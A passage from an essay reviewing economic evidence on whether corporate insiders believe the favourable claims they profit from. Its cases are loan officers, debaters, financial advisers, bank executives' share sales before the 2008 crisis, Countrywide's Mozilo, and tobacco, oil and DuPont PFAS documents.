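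Bénabou proves that if this imbalance is large enough, workers adopt their manager's attitude, whether the manager is in complete denial or faces the facts. The workers influence the manager only when both are partly in denial. The result also holds for one manager with many workers, and Bénabou suggests it would carry over to firms with several layers of management.

The workers in this model sincerely adopt the manager's view, rather than merely flattering the boss, because a world in which the manager is wrong is too unpleasant to contemplate. If the model is right, an outsider who interviewed the staff of such a firm would hear the same honest opinion from everyone and might mistake it for independent confirmation.

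Exxon's climate scientists do not fit this prediction well, since they kept accepting mainstream forecasts while Raymond, the chief executive, disparaged those forecasts. Scientists who publish in academic journals may depend on the respect of people outside the company, which would weaken the chief executive's influence on them.

The model proves that reasonable people could delude one another without any conspiracy, but not that they often do. The result depends on how much traders value hope, which nobody can observe directly. If the traders in the example valued it less, their desk would always accept bad news. When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied such thinking across a whole firm or market, so he relied on case studies and laboratory experiments with individuals. In one experiment, people were assigned to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions varied with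 what they stood to gain, even though they were paid to be accurate.

### Loan officers with a bonus for approving

Professionals might resist this temptation in work they know well. Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested this in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* with loan officers from several Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers judged real applications for small business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed them, so the economists knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers saw only what the lender had known at the time.

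In each session an officer judged six loan applications. Four came from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant whom the lender had turned down. Officers could take part in up to 15 sessions, and the economists assigned the pay scheme at random. Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 rupees for declining. A permissive scheme paid a bonus for every approval, whatever happened to the loan. A strict scheme rewarded good approvals and penalised bad ones. The sums were small, but the economists aimed for average earnings of about one and a half times an officer's usual hourly wage.

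The main analysis covers 14,369 decisions by 206 officers. Under the basic scheme they approved 71 per cent of applications, and the bonus for approvals raised that by about 8 percentage points. Under the strict scheme, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that had gone bad. This is unsurprising, since an officer who wants the bonus should approve more loans whatever he thinks of them.

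Officers also rated each applicant's risk on 15 criteria, producing an overall rating from 0 to 100 in which a higher number meant a safer borrower. Their pay did not depend on the rating, and the economists reminded them of this. The staff running the sessions never reviewed the ratings. Even so, officers on the permissive scheme rated comparable loans as safer.

Cole and colleagues report in their results that the bonus raised ratings by up to 0.16 standard deviations, although their introduction gives a figure as high as 0.3. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.16 moves an average loan from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, and a rise of 0.3 moves it to about the 62nd. The change is modest, but it could hide a real decline in loan quality, because a bank that pays for volume may approve worse loans while its own ratings make them look safer.

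### Is a rating a belief?

An officer's rating may differ from what he privately thinks of the borrower. Cole and colleagues suggest three explanations for the higher scores but cannot tell how much each contributed.

Officers on the permissive scheme may have sincerely thought the loans were safer because they read the files less carefully and missed some warning signs, rather than because of wishful thinking. The evidence for this is weak, since they did not open significantly fewer sections of each file than officers on the basic scheme. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference, and an officer can open a section without reading it properly.

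They may also have wanted to look consistent. An officer who gives an applicant a poor score and then approves the loan looks foolish or greedy, even if nobody has promised to check. He could avoid the embarrassment by raising the score while privately keeping his doubts, which would be a small case of knowing denial.

The remaining possibility is that officers disliked thinking they were approving bad loans for money, and so persuaded themselves that the loans were good. This explanation is closest to Bénabou's account, although the comfort comes from a clear conscience rather than the prospect of a good outcome.

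A revealed-belief test would need to tie officers' pay to the accuracy of their ratings, for example by paying them for ratings that predicted repayment. In some sessions, officers could lose an advance of 200 rupees by approving bad loans, but this penalised wrong approvals rather than wrong ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pay changes what professionals write in a risk assessment, but only suggestive evidence that it changes what they believe. The officers' ratings did predict default under every pay scheme, so they were not filling in the form carelessly, which counts in favour of belief.

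### Debaters who had to argue one side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, did pay people for accurate beliefs. They ran their experiment at four international debating competitions, in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and online in 2020 and 2021. Teams are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion, then have 15 minutes to prepare and may not research the topic. In the study, 473 debaters from 58 countries argued 19 motions on subjects such as the regulation of technology companies.

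Just before each debate, the economists asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. If true, this would help the team arguing for the motion.

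A debater's chance of winning a cash prize depended on how close their answer was to the truth. Someone who gave a statement a 70 per cent probability had a 91 per cent chance of the prize if it was true and a 51 per cent chance if it was false. Under this rule, debaters who want the prize do best by reporting exactly what they believe.

At the start of each competition, before anyone had a side to argue, the debaters who would later argue for a motion and those who would oppose it gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for a motion rated facts that helped it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, a gap of 0.26 standard deviations. They were also 5.9 points more confident that other teams on their side would win the parallel debates, which did not depend on their own skill. The side they were arguing had little effect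 on how they divided money between charities before the debate, and only a small effect afterwards.

The debaters changed their minds less than people in laboratory studies had. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in seven earlier studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect the laboratory effects were larger because journals prefer striking results and researchers choose topics on which people are easy to sway.

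### Why better pay for accuracy did not help

For the online competitions, the economists randomly varied the prize between 5 and 50 euros. If debaters had been careless, or had given loyal answers they did not believe, the larger prize should have made them more accurate. Their factual beliefs did not become noticeably more accurate, and the gap between the two sides was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence in their own side fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but chance could explain that fall.

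This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because only 277 debaters took part online, too few to rule out that the larger prize halved the gap in factual beliefs. Bias also cost the debaters little, even when the prize was 50 euros. Schwardmann and colleagues compared them with the adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. The adjudicators' better answers would have earned about 2 euros more than the debaters' answers when the prize was 50 euros, and 19 cents more when it was 5. A securitization manager who bought a second home in 2005 risked far more money on his opinion. The experiment therefore shows only that some people will hold a convenient belief when it costs them little.

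Debaters may shift their beliefs because, when preparing, they look mostly for arguments that help their side and then fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. Of the arguments the online debaters could list before speaking, 57 per cent favoured their own side. The debaters learned more opposing arguments during an hour of hearing the other side, but the gap in factual beliefs was still 5.1 points afterwards, and most of it remained the next day.

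Experience reduced the bias only partly. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among the more experienced half of the debaters and 10 among the rest, but the more experienced debaters' confidence in their own side was no less biased. Online adjudicators who were asked to guess the gap in factual beliefs anticipated the effect but overestimated it, expecting 10.5 points when the true figure at those competitions was 7.8.

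Believing one's own case also seems to help. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they drew received higher scores. A company may therefore be better served by a spokesman who believes its message, and the spokesman may do better if he comes to believe it.

The debaters resemble the tobacco companies' lawyers and public relations staff more than mortgage traders, because their task was to persuade. But a gap of 7 points is the difference between thinking a fact 46.5 per cent likely and 53.5 per cent likely. It would not turn someone who accepted the evidence on lung cancer into a doubter. The organisers also chose motions with good arguments on both sides, and the debate over smoking no longer had those after 1964. Years of arguing for one side might have a larger effect than 15 minutes, but the economists could follow the debaters for only two days.

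### Advisers who bought what they sold

The Canadian financial advisers had been selling funds for much longer, and their own savings were at stake. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the advisers put those savings into much the same costly funds as their clients.

A wish to tell clients "I own this one too" is unlikely to be the general explanation for why advisers bought poor funds for themselves. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if he chose to show it, so an adviser who bought expensive funds only to show clients would have held better ones privately. But the funds that advisers bought only for themselves were more expensive than the ones they bought only for clients. According to the 2017 version of the study, the advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year if they had copied their clients' portfolios.

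Holding a bad fund to show it to clients also costs an adviser more if he has a lot of his own money invested. Advisers whose personal portfolios were large relative to the sums they managed for clients should therefore have been the least willing to do it. Instead, their investments resembled their clients' more closely. For instance, Linnainmaa and colleagues measured how strongly advisers and their clients shared a habit of buying funds that had recently done well. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, the figure was 0.11 for advisers with the smallest relative portfolios and 0.36 for those with the largest.

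The strongest evidence comes from the more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. Nearly 90 per cent of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. The average yearly fee they paid on their investments fell by 0.14 percentage points, but only because they moved money into bond funds and similar investments. The funds they chose were still as expensive as before compared with others of the same type. They no longer had clients to impress, so the simplest explanation is that they believed in these funds.

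Sincere belief and salesmanship can coexist, however. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an early version of the same research, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, but that most invested their own money just as their clients did. The data came from two firms in one country, where the law did not oblige advisers to put clients' interests first, so advisers elsewhere may behave differently.

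### Selection and conversion

An industry can end up full of believers through *selection*, by attracting and keeping people who already hold the favourable view, or through *conversion*, by changing the minds of people who join. Suppose 70 of a firm's 100 employees think its product is safe. If all 70 thought so before they applied, the firm selected them. If only 30 did, and the other 40 changed their minds after they were hired, the firm converted those 40.

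The difference matters because only a converted employee got his belief from the job. An employee whom the firm selected would have held the same view if he had been a teacher or a plumber, so his belief is not motivated in the sense used here, even though it suits his employer.

The experiments with loan officers and debaters were designed to exclude selection. The same officers worked under different pay schemes, and debaters were assigned sides at random, so any change in belief must have come from the pay or the task. Cole and colleagues also gave some officers personality tests, and found that optimistic or overconfident officers did not respond more strongly to the pay schemes than others. This suggests that a reward can influence the work of fairly ordinary people. But because nobody in either experiment could choose a job or a side, the results do not show how many believers in a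 real industry held their views before they joined it.

Only the study of financial advisers can separate selection from conversion in a real industry, because it follows some advisers from before they took the job, when they were clients of the firm. If commissions had converted them, they should have started buying worse funds once they began to earn commissions, but they didn't. They chased past success about as much as before. The funds they bought had done better over the previous year than about 67 per cent of all funds before they became advisers, and about 64 per cent afterwards. They put almost everything into actively managed funds both before and after, and their average charges fell slightly. Over new advisers' first ten years in the job, there was no clear trend in how much they chased past success, how well they spread their risks or how expensive their funds were. The one change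 was that they traded a smaller share of their portfolios, apparently because the portfolios had grown.

There is slight evidence that the job attracted people with a particular outlook. Before they had anything to sell, the future advisers chased past returns more than the average client, who bought funds that had beaten about 60 per cent of the others over the previous year, though this comparison does not adjust for age or wealth. Ordinary clients also strongly preferred actively managed funds, so the firms hardly needed to search for advisers who believed in active management.

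The results rule out a large change when someone starts earning commissions, but not a gradual one that began earlier. Some of the future advisers may already have worked at the firm in another role, such as clerk, and many were probably taking advice from one of its advisers. They could have picked up the industry's beliefs before the records begin.

Rewards can still matter when firms select people for their beliefs. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm that profits from expensive funds may deliberately hire advisers who sincerely recommend them. The firm's profits would then explain why its clients heard only one opinion, without any adviser needing to lie or change his mind.

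The adviser study and the experiments do not contradict each other. A bonus can bias a particular judgment even when a person's general outlook predates the job and never changes because of it. The existing evidence does not show whether incentives or prior outlook mattered more for the securitization managers. To find out, researchers would need to know how the managers invested before they joined the business and compare them with people of the same age and income who went into other work.

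## Did bank executives know more than their managers? Evidence from their share sales

The securitization managers who bought second homes in 2005 do not seem to have expected a crash, but their superiors may have. Top executives held large amounts of their own banks' stock, which is easier to sell than a house. While the managers were buying property, executives at some of the banks that later did worst were selling more of their shares than before.

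Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, conclude from bank executives' share sales that insiders knew their banks were taking excessive risks. If so, the traders may have believed in the housing boom while their banks' executives recognized the danger. Other economists who studied executives' shares concluded that the crisis surprised chief executives.

### Sales before house prices peaked

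Officers and directors of American companies have to report their trades in the company's shares, usually within two business days. In the working paper version of the study, Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016) used these reports to track insiders' trades at 170 listed banks. They divided the insiders into the top five executives (the chairman, president, CEO, CFO and COO), other officers, and independent directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the bank.

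For each group, the economists added up the shares sold on the open market between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked. They expressed the total as a percentage of the bank's market value and subtracted the same figure for 2004. They checked whether this change in selling predicted how the bank's shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008, when the average bank in the sample lost 28 per cent a year.

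The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely a figure varies around its average. For the top executives' change in selling, one standard deviation was 0.45 per cent of the bank's market value, or roughly $1.9 million of extra sales at the median bank, which was worth about $430 million. A bank whose top executives had increased their selling by one standard deviation more than those at another bank did 7.33 percentage points worse in the crisis.

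The relationship was stronger at the 63 banks with the most property loans for their size. At these banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in executives' share sales was associated with returns 13.33 percentage points lower, about a third of the banks' average loss of roughly 40 per cent. Executives' sales did not significantly predict returns at the 62 banks with the fewest property loans. We would expect this pattern if executives were selling because they knew how heavily their banks depended on housing.

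Sales by independent directors and other officers did not significantly predict returns. Akin and colleagues take this as further evidence that the top executives were acting on better information. The estimate for directors is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the top executives', but the estimate for other officers has a margin of error about twice the size of that effect. We therefore cannot tell from this study whether the top five executives knew more than the officers just below them. Those officers were also senior enough to have to report their trades, so they were not much like the mid-level traders whose homes Cheng and colleagues studied.

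The executives' sales were also a weak guide to how any particular bank would perform. On their own, they explain under 5 per cent of the differences in returns across all 170 banks, and 16 per cent among the banks most exposed to property. When the economists allowed for other differences between the exposed banks, such as size and past returns, the 13-point effect shrank to about 10 points.

Top executives as a whole sold at a slightly lower monthly rate than in 2004. On average, they sold 0.29 per cent of their bank in the later 15-month period, compared with about 0.25 per cent in the 12 months of 2004. Selling rose at 120 of the 170 banks, but the later period was three months longer, and the study included only banks where a top executive sold shares during it. The study's evidence is about which executives sold more, and it implicates at most those at the riskier banks.

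### What the sellers may have known

An executive had good reason to sell if he knew that his bank had made more risky property loans than investors realised, and that its shares were therefore overpriced. He did not need to foresee a national crash. Akin and colleagues similarly write that the sales do not require any special talent for prediction. A trader who priced mortgage bonds might know his own product better than the chief executive did, yet have little idea how exposed the whole bank was to housing.

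If so, the executives' share sales and the managers' house purchases could both reflect what each group believed. An executive could think his bank was taking too much risk and still expect house prices to hold up.

After their executives sold shares, the riskier banks did not cut their borrowing, property lending or dividends any more than other banks did. Executives who expected disaster and cared about their shareholders would have tried to cut all three. The sellers may instead have cared mainly about their own money, as Akin and colleagues believe. Cutting would also have been difficult, because a bank cannot shrink its loan book in a few months and a lower dividend would have alarmed investors. The simplest explanation is that many of the sellers expected nothing worse than a fall in the share price.

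The timing is also open to dispute, because sales between July 2006 and June 2007, the year before the crisis, did not predict which banks would suffer. Akin and colleagues explain this with a theory of insider trading in which people who expect a crash sell early and then stop, because they fear prosecution or have already sold as much as they think acceptable. The theory is reasonable, but it makes the claim of foresight harder to refute, because holding shares just before the crisis then also counts as evidence of foresight.

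### Chief executives who kept their shares

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010) covers that later period and reaches the opposite conclusion. Its sample of large lenders and investment banks included Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and Countrywide. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his own bank worth more than eight times his annual pay.

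The economists could follow the trades of 88 chief executives through 2007 and 2008. More than three quarters of them reported no sales. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on shares that had been worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006, and nearly all of that loss came from shares they had kept. The median loss was much smaller, at $5.1 million, because a few people with very large holdings raised the average. The proportion of their options that were not worth exercising, because the exercise price was above the market price, rose from 12 per cent at the end of 2006 to about 70 per cent two years later.

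A chief executive can also keep his shares and protect himself with a private contract that pays out if they fall. Insiders have had to report such contracts since 1996, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for them but found none.

They also found that banks did worse when their chief executives stood to gain or lose more money from changes in the share price. An increase of one standard deviation in that stake was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis. If the chief executives had understood the danger, those with the most to lose should have steered their banks away from it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives took risks that they mistakenly believed would be good for shareholders and for themselves.

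This is good evidence that the typical chief executive did not expect his bank's shares to collapse in 2007 or 2008, but weaker evidence about what he expected in 2005. The economists started with the shares people still held at the end of 2006, so the data don't show whether someone had already sold half his stock.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

The size of a loss can also mislead if we do not know how much the person had already made. Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, supposedly lost $1 billion when the bank failed in September 2008. People who doubted that pay had caused the crisis often cited him, because having that much at stake gave him a very strong reason to keep the bank alive.

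Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, which collapsed in March 2008, had taken out of their firms since 2000. In January 2009 dollars, the ten executives received $491 million in cash bonuses and sold shares for $1,966 million, which together averaged about $246 million each (The Baseline Scenario, *The Myth of Dick Fuld*, 2009). Bebchuk and colleagues wrote in the Financial Times that the executives had been "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership (*Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped*).

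Fuld took home about $461 million over the period. His share sales rose from $20 million in 2004 to $98 million in 2005, an increase Akin and colleagues find striking. Because it came the year before house prices peaked, the increase could reflect foresight, but he may have had many other reasons to sell. Lehman's other top executives increased their sales only from $62 million to $71 million.

The totals show that the executives came out ahead, which is a different matter from whether they saw the end coming. Suppose a strategy brings a chief executive $20 million a year in bonuses and share sales, but has a 10 per cent chance each year of ruining the bank. Ruin would cost him that year's money and wipe out the $50 million of shares he still holds. His expected gain each year, in millions of dollars, is

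(0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 50) = 13.

The bet is worth taking for him even if he knows the exact odds. If the bank fails in the sixth year, he loses $50 million but has already taken out $100 million. A chief executive who thought the bank was perfectly safe would show the same loss on paper.

We can infer from Fuld's loss that he did not expect Lehman to fail when it did, unless something prevented him from selling. Like the managers' house purchases, his loss is evidence against certainty of a crash but not against milder doubts.

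Bebchuk and colleagues mainly asked whether pay had encouraged recklessness, and their figures are strong evidence that it could have. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), who studied 14 of the largest American banks, also argue that pay led to excessive risk and doubt that managers were unaware of it. But a reward for taking risks encourages optimists as well as cynics, and it may encourage optimists more, because they also expect to keep the $50 million.

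### Selling when house prices turned

To study when bank insiders sold their shares, the economist Peter Cziraki (2011) sorted 100 banks into three groups by how badly their shares did in the crisis. His working paper, *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis*, found no difference in selling during 2004 and 2005 between insiders at the worst-performing banks and those at the best. A gap opened in mid-2006, when national house prices first fell.

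Chief executives sold most heavily. In 2006 those at the worst banks sold about 9 percentage points more of their holdings than those at the best. They usually sold about 4 per cent in a year. By 2007 there was no consistent difference, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found. The selling began at least 12 months before bank shares fell, so these insiders acted well before other investors.

Cziraki tried to rule out some innocent explanations. The pattern remained after he allowed for pay, past share returns and how much stock the executives already owned, and when he left out people who were about to leave the bank. In the published article, Cziraki (2018) reports that insiders at the banks most exposed to housing were 20 per cent more likely to sell from mid-2006 than insiders at the least exposed banks. He concludes that these insiders changed their minds about their banks' investments once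 house prices turned.

The falling prices were public news, but insiders had a better idea of what they meant for their own bank, because outsiders could not easily see which mortgages backed its securities. Independent directors seem to have understood this too. At the banks whose shares moved most closely with mortgage securities, independent directors sold 59 per cent more than usual in the first quarter of falling prices and 82 per cent more in the second. Executives sold 33 and 44 per cent more.

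Cziraki's account conflicts with that of Akin and colleagues, who found that insiders' sales predicted banks' returns only if they came before the peak. Akin and colleagues attribute the disagreement about 2005 to their method: they studied more banks, grouped the insiders differently, and used every bank's return instead of comparing two groups of banks. Their sample includes many small lenders, whose executives may have known about nearly every large property loan their bank held. But their result held in a smaller sample of 44 mostly larger banks, where they could also account for executives' pay.

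Cziraki's dates fit the rest of the evidence more easily. An executive who sold in 2005, while his bank's property loans were still performing well, would have needed some foresight, or at least a low opinion of the bank. By late 2006, he needed only to read the news and know what his bank owned. He would still have been ahead of the market, because the price of insurance on subprime securities did not move until early 2007.

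An executive who sold in late 2006 may therefore have been sincere during the boom and then, if he kept reassuring investors in public, knowingly denied the problems. Share sales alone cannot show this, because we also need to know what he said and thought.

### Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide

We have all three for Angelo Mozilo. He co-founded Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender of the boom, and was its chief executive until 2008. In June 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him for fraud and insider trading and quoted his e-mails in its complaint.

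In the spring of 2006 Mozilo told colleagues that he had never seen a more "toxic" product than Countrywide's subprime loans that covered the full price of a house. He also worried about loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest, so that their debt grew. In May he told an investor conference that the performance of these loans was well understood. The next day he warned colleagues that much higher arrears were only a matter of time. In September he wrote that the company was "flying blind" on how the loans would do if house prices fell and unemployment rose.

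In autumn 2006 Mozilo set up several plans to sell shares. From November 2006 to October 2007 he exercised options on about 5.1 million Countrywide shares and sold them at a gain of nearly $140 million. He denied wrongdoing. He was 67 when he set up the first plan, and his defenders said he was diversifying for retirement under plans the company's lawyers had approved.

Mozilo settled the case in October 2010, days before the trial, without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty and repay $45 million in gains, and he accepted a lifetime ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Federal prosecutors closed a criminal investigation a few months later without charging him. A defendant may settle to avoid the risk and cost of a trial, so we can't infer what he believed from the size of the payment.

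Mozilo's e-mails show that he thought some of Countrywide's loans were dangerous and that he was much less sure about others than he had told investors. That is knowing denial about how well the company understood its risks. The e-mails do not show that he expected Countrywide to collapse, since his phrase "flying blind" suggests that he did not know what would happen.

Without the e-mails, Mozilo's sales would be ambiguous. They came after house prices had turned, which fits Cziraki's account. Large studies can also miss sales like his. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, for example, excluded shares that executives acquired through options and sold at once. Including such sales may not help much, because Akin and colleagues found that sales linked to options did not predict returns in the crisis, and that their main result grew stronger when they left those sales out.

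### Other reasons to sell or hold

Executives often sell for reasons unrelated to bad news. A chief executive with $50 million in his own bank's shares and $5 million elsewhere is taking a foolish risk even if the bank is sound, and a financial adviser would tell him to sell some. This reason grows stronger as the bank's shares rise. The banks whose shares had risen most in 2004 tended to do worst in the crisis, so their executives may have sold to diversify rather than because they expected trouble. Akin and colleagues allowed for past returns and still found an effect, but they had no data on the executives' other savings.

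Taxes can lead executives to sell shares or to keep them. An executive who is paid in shares may have to sell some to cover the income tax on them, while one who bought shares at a low price long ago may keep them to avoid tax on the gain.

Many executives also sell through plans like Mozilo's, which fix the timing or price of sales in advance. American rules protect an executive from a charge of insider trading over such sales if he had no important secret information when he adopted the plan. The date of the plan is a better guide to his beliefs than the date of a planned sale. We can learn little about his beliefs in 2006 from a sale that year under a plan from 2003, though he could perhaps have cancelled the plan.

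Holding shares is also ambiguous evidence of what an executive believed. Many firms require their executives to own stock, and a chief executive who sells a lot may frighten investors and lower the price of the shares he has left. He may also keep his shares out of loyalty or pride, particularly if he built the company. An executive who secretly feared a crash could therefore have kept his shares and lost a fortune.

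Comparing executives across many banks removes some of these problems, since ordinary tax bills and divorces should be about as common at good banks as at bad ones. It does not rule out other motives for selling that were stronger at the riskier banks. In an article published by Imperial College London, Akin and colleagues recommend that bank supervisors treat heavy selling by top executives as a warning sign, but admit that the sign may stop working once bankers realise that supervisors are watching.

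### How to reconcile the houses and the shares

The two sets of evidence cover different people and different assets. Researchers could close much of the gap by looking up the homes of the top executives at Akin and colleagues' 170 banks in the same property records that Cheng and colleagues used for the managers.

| What the executive believed in 2005 | His bank's shares | His own homes |
|---|---|---|
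| Neither housing nor his bank was in danger | Sells at his usual rate | Buys and sells like other wealthy people |
| His bank was riskier than investors thought | Sells more than usual | Buys and sells like other wealthy people |
| A national housing crash was coming | Sells more than usual | Sells spare homes and avoids buying |

If the executives who sold their shares were also buying second homes, they were probably worried about their banks rather than housing. If they were selling their spare homes too, they knew something about housing their managers did not, or at least believed it more firmly.

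Data on the managers' trades in their employers' shares would also help. Most managers were too junior to have to report these trades, but the companies that run employee share schemes would have records. If a manager bought a condominium in 2005 and sold his Lehman shares in the same month, that would count against the view that the middle ranks suspected nothing. For the executives, researchers would need to know when they adopted their trading plans, which internal risk reports they had received by then, and what they did with the proceeds. The proceeds matter because an executive who sold his bank's shares and bought a housebuilder's was not expecting a housing crash.

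## Why housing insiders and tobacco insiders differed

Securitization managers and tobacco chemists both earned their living from industries whose favourable claims turned out to be false. The managers seem to have believed those claims, since they bought second homes near the top of the market. Many of the chemists did not believe their industry's claims, and some told their superiors so in writing. Rewards alone therefore cannot explain when insiders come to believe the claims they profit from.

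Four differences between the industries might explain why their insiders differed in what they believed. The bad news about cigarettes came from laboratories and studies of patients, while the bad news about housing was a disputed forecast. Cigarettes killed customers, while the housing crash hurt bankers as well as customers. In the tobacco companies, the people who studied the danger were not the ones who spoke to the public. The companies also faced lawsuits that made any admission dangerous.

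### Evidence that leaves room for doubt

By 1964 smoking had already harmed many people, and researchers had compared smokers' death rates with those of non-smokers. A mortgage trader in 2005 had to predict something that had not happened yet, using data that included no national fall in house prices. He could believe in the boom without rejecting anything a competent colleague had measured.

The gap of about 7 percentage points between opposing debaters' beliefs suggests why it matters how sure insiders would have been of a danger without a reward. If a reward lowered anyone's estimate of a danger by that much, a trader who would have put the chance of a crash at 15 per cent would put it at 8 per cent, and might buy a condominium. But a chemist who would have been 95 per cent sure that smoking causes cancer would still be 88 per cent sure, and could not honestly call cigarettes safe.

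The oil companies show that the distinction between a measurement and a forecast is too crude. Exxon's scientists accepted forecasts of warming that they could not yet detect, but they were relying on well-understood physics, and independent scientists had reached similar answers. Economists in 2005 had no such agreement about house prices. A better test seems to be whether informed people with nothing at stake agreed about the danger. By that test, tobacco executives had no excuse for doubt after 1964, yet their companies' public position hardly changed. The state of the evidence therefore does not explain what insiders said, though it may explain what they believed.

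### Who suffers from the mistake

Bénabou's model of collective denial predicts that housing insiders would be less realistic than tobacco insiders if their fate depended on their colleagues, because the truth would then be too frightening to accept. A tobacco executive could accept that cigarettes killed smokers and still expect to keep his salary, so he had less need to deceive himself. A simple view of incentives predicts the opposite, because a housing manager who stood to lose his own money had a strong reason to find out the truth.

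This explanation fits the contrast, but the evidence for it is thin. Guilt can also push people towards a comfortable belief. It may have done so among the Indian loan officers who gave higher ratings when they earned a bonus for approvals, and a tobacco executive had far more to feel guilty about. Global warming is another difficulty, since Exxon's scientists and Lee Raymond would live with the same climate but reached different conclusions about it.

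### Different jobs and the fear of lawsuits

Mortgage managers and tobacco chemists differ in occupation as well as industry. Chemists learn to report results, and they may lose the respect of other chemists if they deny those results. Mortgage managers had no outside profession whose members would judge their opinions about house prices.

The contrast shrinks when we compare people of similar rank. Bank analysts, like tobacco scientists, understood their product fairly well, even though they misjudged house prices. Most bank chief executives kept their shares, but Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide expressed more doubt in private than he did to investors. We do not know what most tobacco chief executives believed. The clearest difference is therefore between tobacco's scientists and housing's traders, and the difference in their jobs may explain much of it.

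The risk of lawsuits explains what companies said better than it explains what their employees thought. Any admission by a cigarette company that smoking was harmful would have helped the smokers who sued it, whereas a bank that warned about house prices in 2005 mainly risked losing business.

The law can also affect beliefs indirectly, by making knowledge legally risky. A court cannot force a company to hand over a study it never carried out, so managers may prefer not to investigate.

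### How much of the contrast comes from the evidence

Researchers have studied housing insiders mainly through their private choices, and tobacco and oil insiders through documents. If researchers had swapped the methods, the industries might look more alike. Lawyers found e-mails in which bankers called mortgage securities garbage, and a historian who had read only those e-mails would probably conclude that the bankers knew the securities were bad. If tobacco executives had kept smoking after 1964 at the same rate as executives in other industries, an economist who had only that figure might conclude that they believed cigarettes were safe.

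The documents that reach the public are also a biased sample. Toxic Docs, an online archive with millions of pages on industrial poisons, began with papers that the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner received while working on lawsuits, according to *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement*. Lawyers sue companies they suspect of wrongdoing and look for proof that someone knew, and they find less of it when the company made an honest mistake.

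Suppose 100 companies sell products that turn out to be harmful, and insiders at 20 of them knew about the harm. Lawyers open the files of 15 of those 20 companies, but of only 5 of the other 80. Insiders who knew will then appear in 15 of the 20 published archives, or 75 per cent, although only 20 per cent of the companies had such insiders.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies try to conceal incriminating evidence. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) describes a 1994 DuPont memo about a toxic chemical. Recipients had to return their numbered copies for shredding, and an in-house lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about the same chemical. Chemical companies have also offered victims larger settlements in return for confidentiality.

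These biases make the archives a poor guide to how often insiders deny what they know to be true. They matter less when judging what a particular person believed, because a tobacco chemist's memo is good evidence of what he thought, however it became public.

### DuPont, 3M and PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of industrial chemicals that repel water and grease and barely break down in nature. From 1951, 3M supplied one of them, PFOA (also called C8), to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA got into a nearby river, the air and the local drinking water.

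*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents from 1961 to 2006 with the published science. All 39 came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont. The table combines the paper's findings with those of Shapira and Zingales.

| Year | What the companies found | What they did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | DuPont's chief toxicologist found that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers | Her report advised staff to handle them "with extreme care" |
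| 1978 | A DuPont doctor found unusually many raised liver enzymes among workers near Teflon production | DuPont adopted a looser definition of normal and reported no conclusive evidence of a problem |
| 1979 | Two dogs died after a single dose of about half a gram | A 1980 memo shared by 3M and DuPont compared the chemical's toxicity to that of table salt |
| 1981 | 3M reported eye defects in unborn rats, and two babies of exposed DuPont workers had eye or nostril defects | DuPont moved women out of the unit, but told staff it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects there |
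| 1984 | DuPont found PFOA in tap water near the plant | It did not tell residents and more than doubled production |
| 1988 | DuPont learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals | A draft press release in 1991 denied any known harm to people at the levels detected |

The birth defects were alarming but not conclusive. Shapira and Zingales count seven babies, while Gaber and colleagues count eight pregnancies. About 3 per cent of American babies have a major birth defect, so two or more cases among seven babies would occur by chance in roughly one in 60 such groups. The defects also resembled those in 3M's rats, so telling staff that there was no evidence was misleading.

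The 1981 findings reached the vice-president in charge of the Teflon business. In May 1984 the heads of nine business units met at DuPont's headquarters to discuss PFOA with scientists and lawyers. According to Shapira and Zingales, the executives understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping its use. Replacing it would have put $100–200 million of annual profit at risk. An incinerator would have cost only $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, but the executives did not approve that either.

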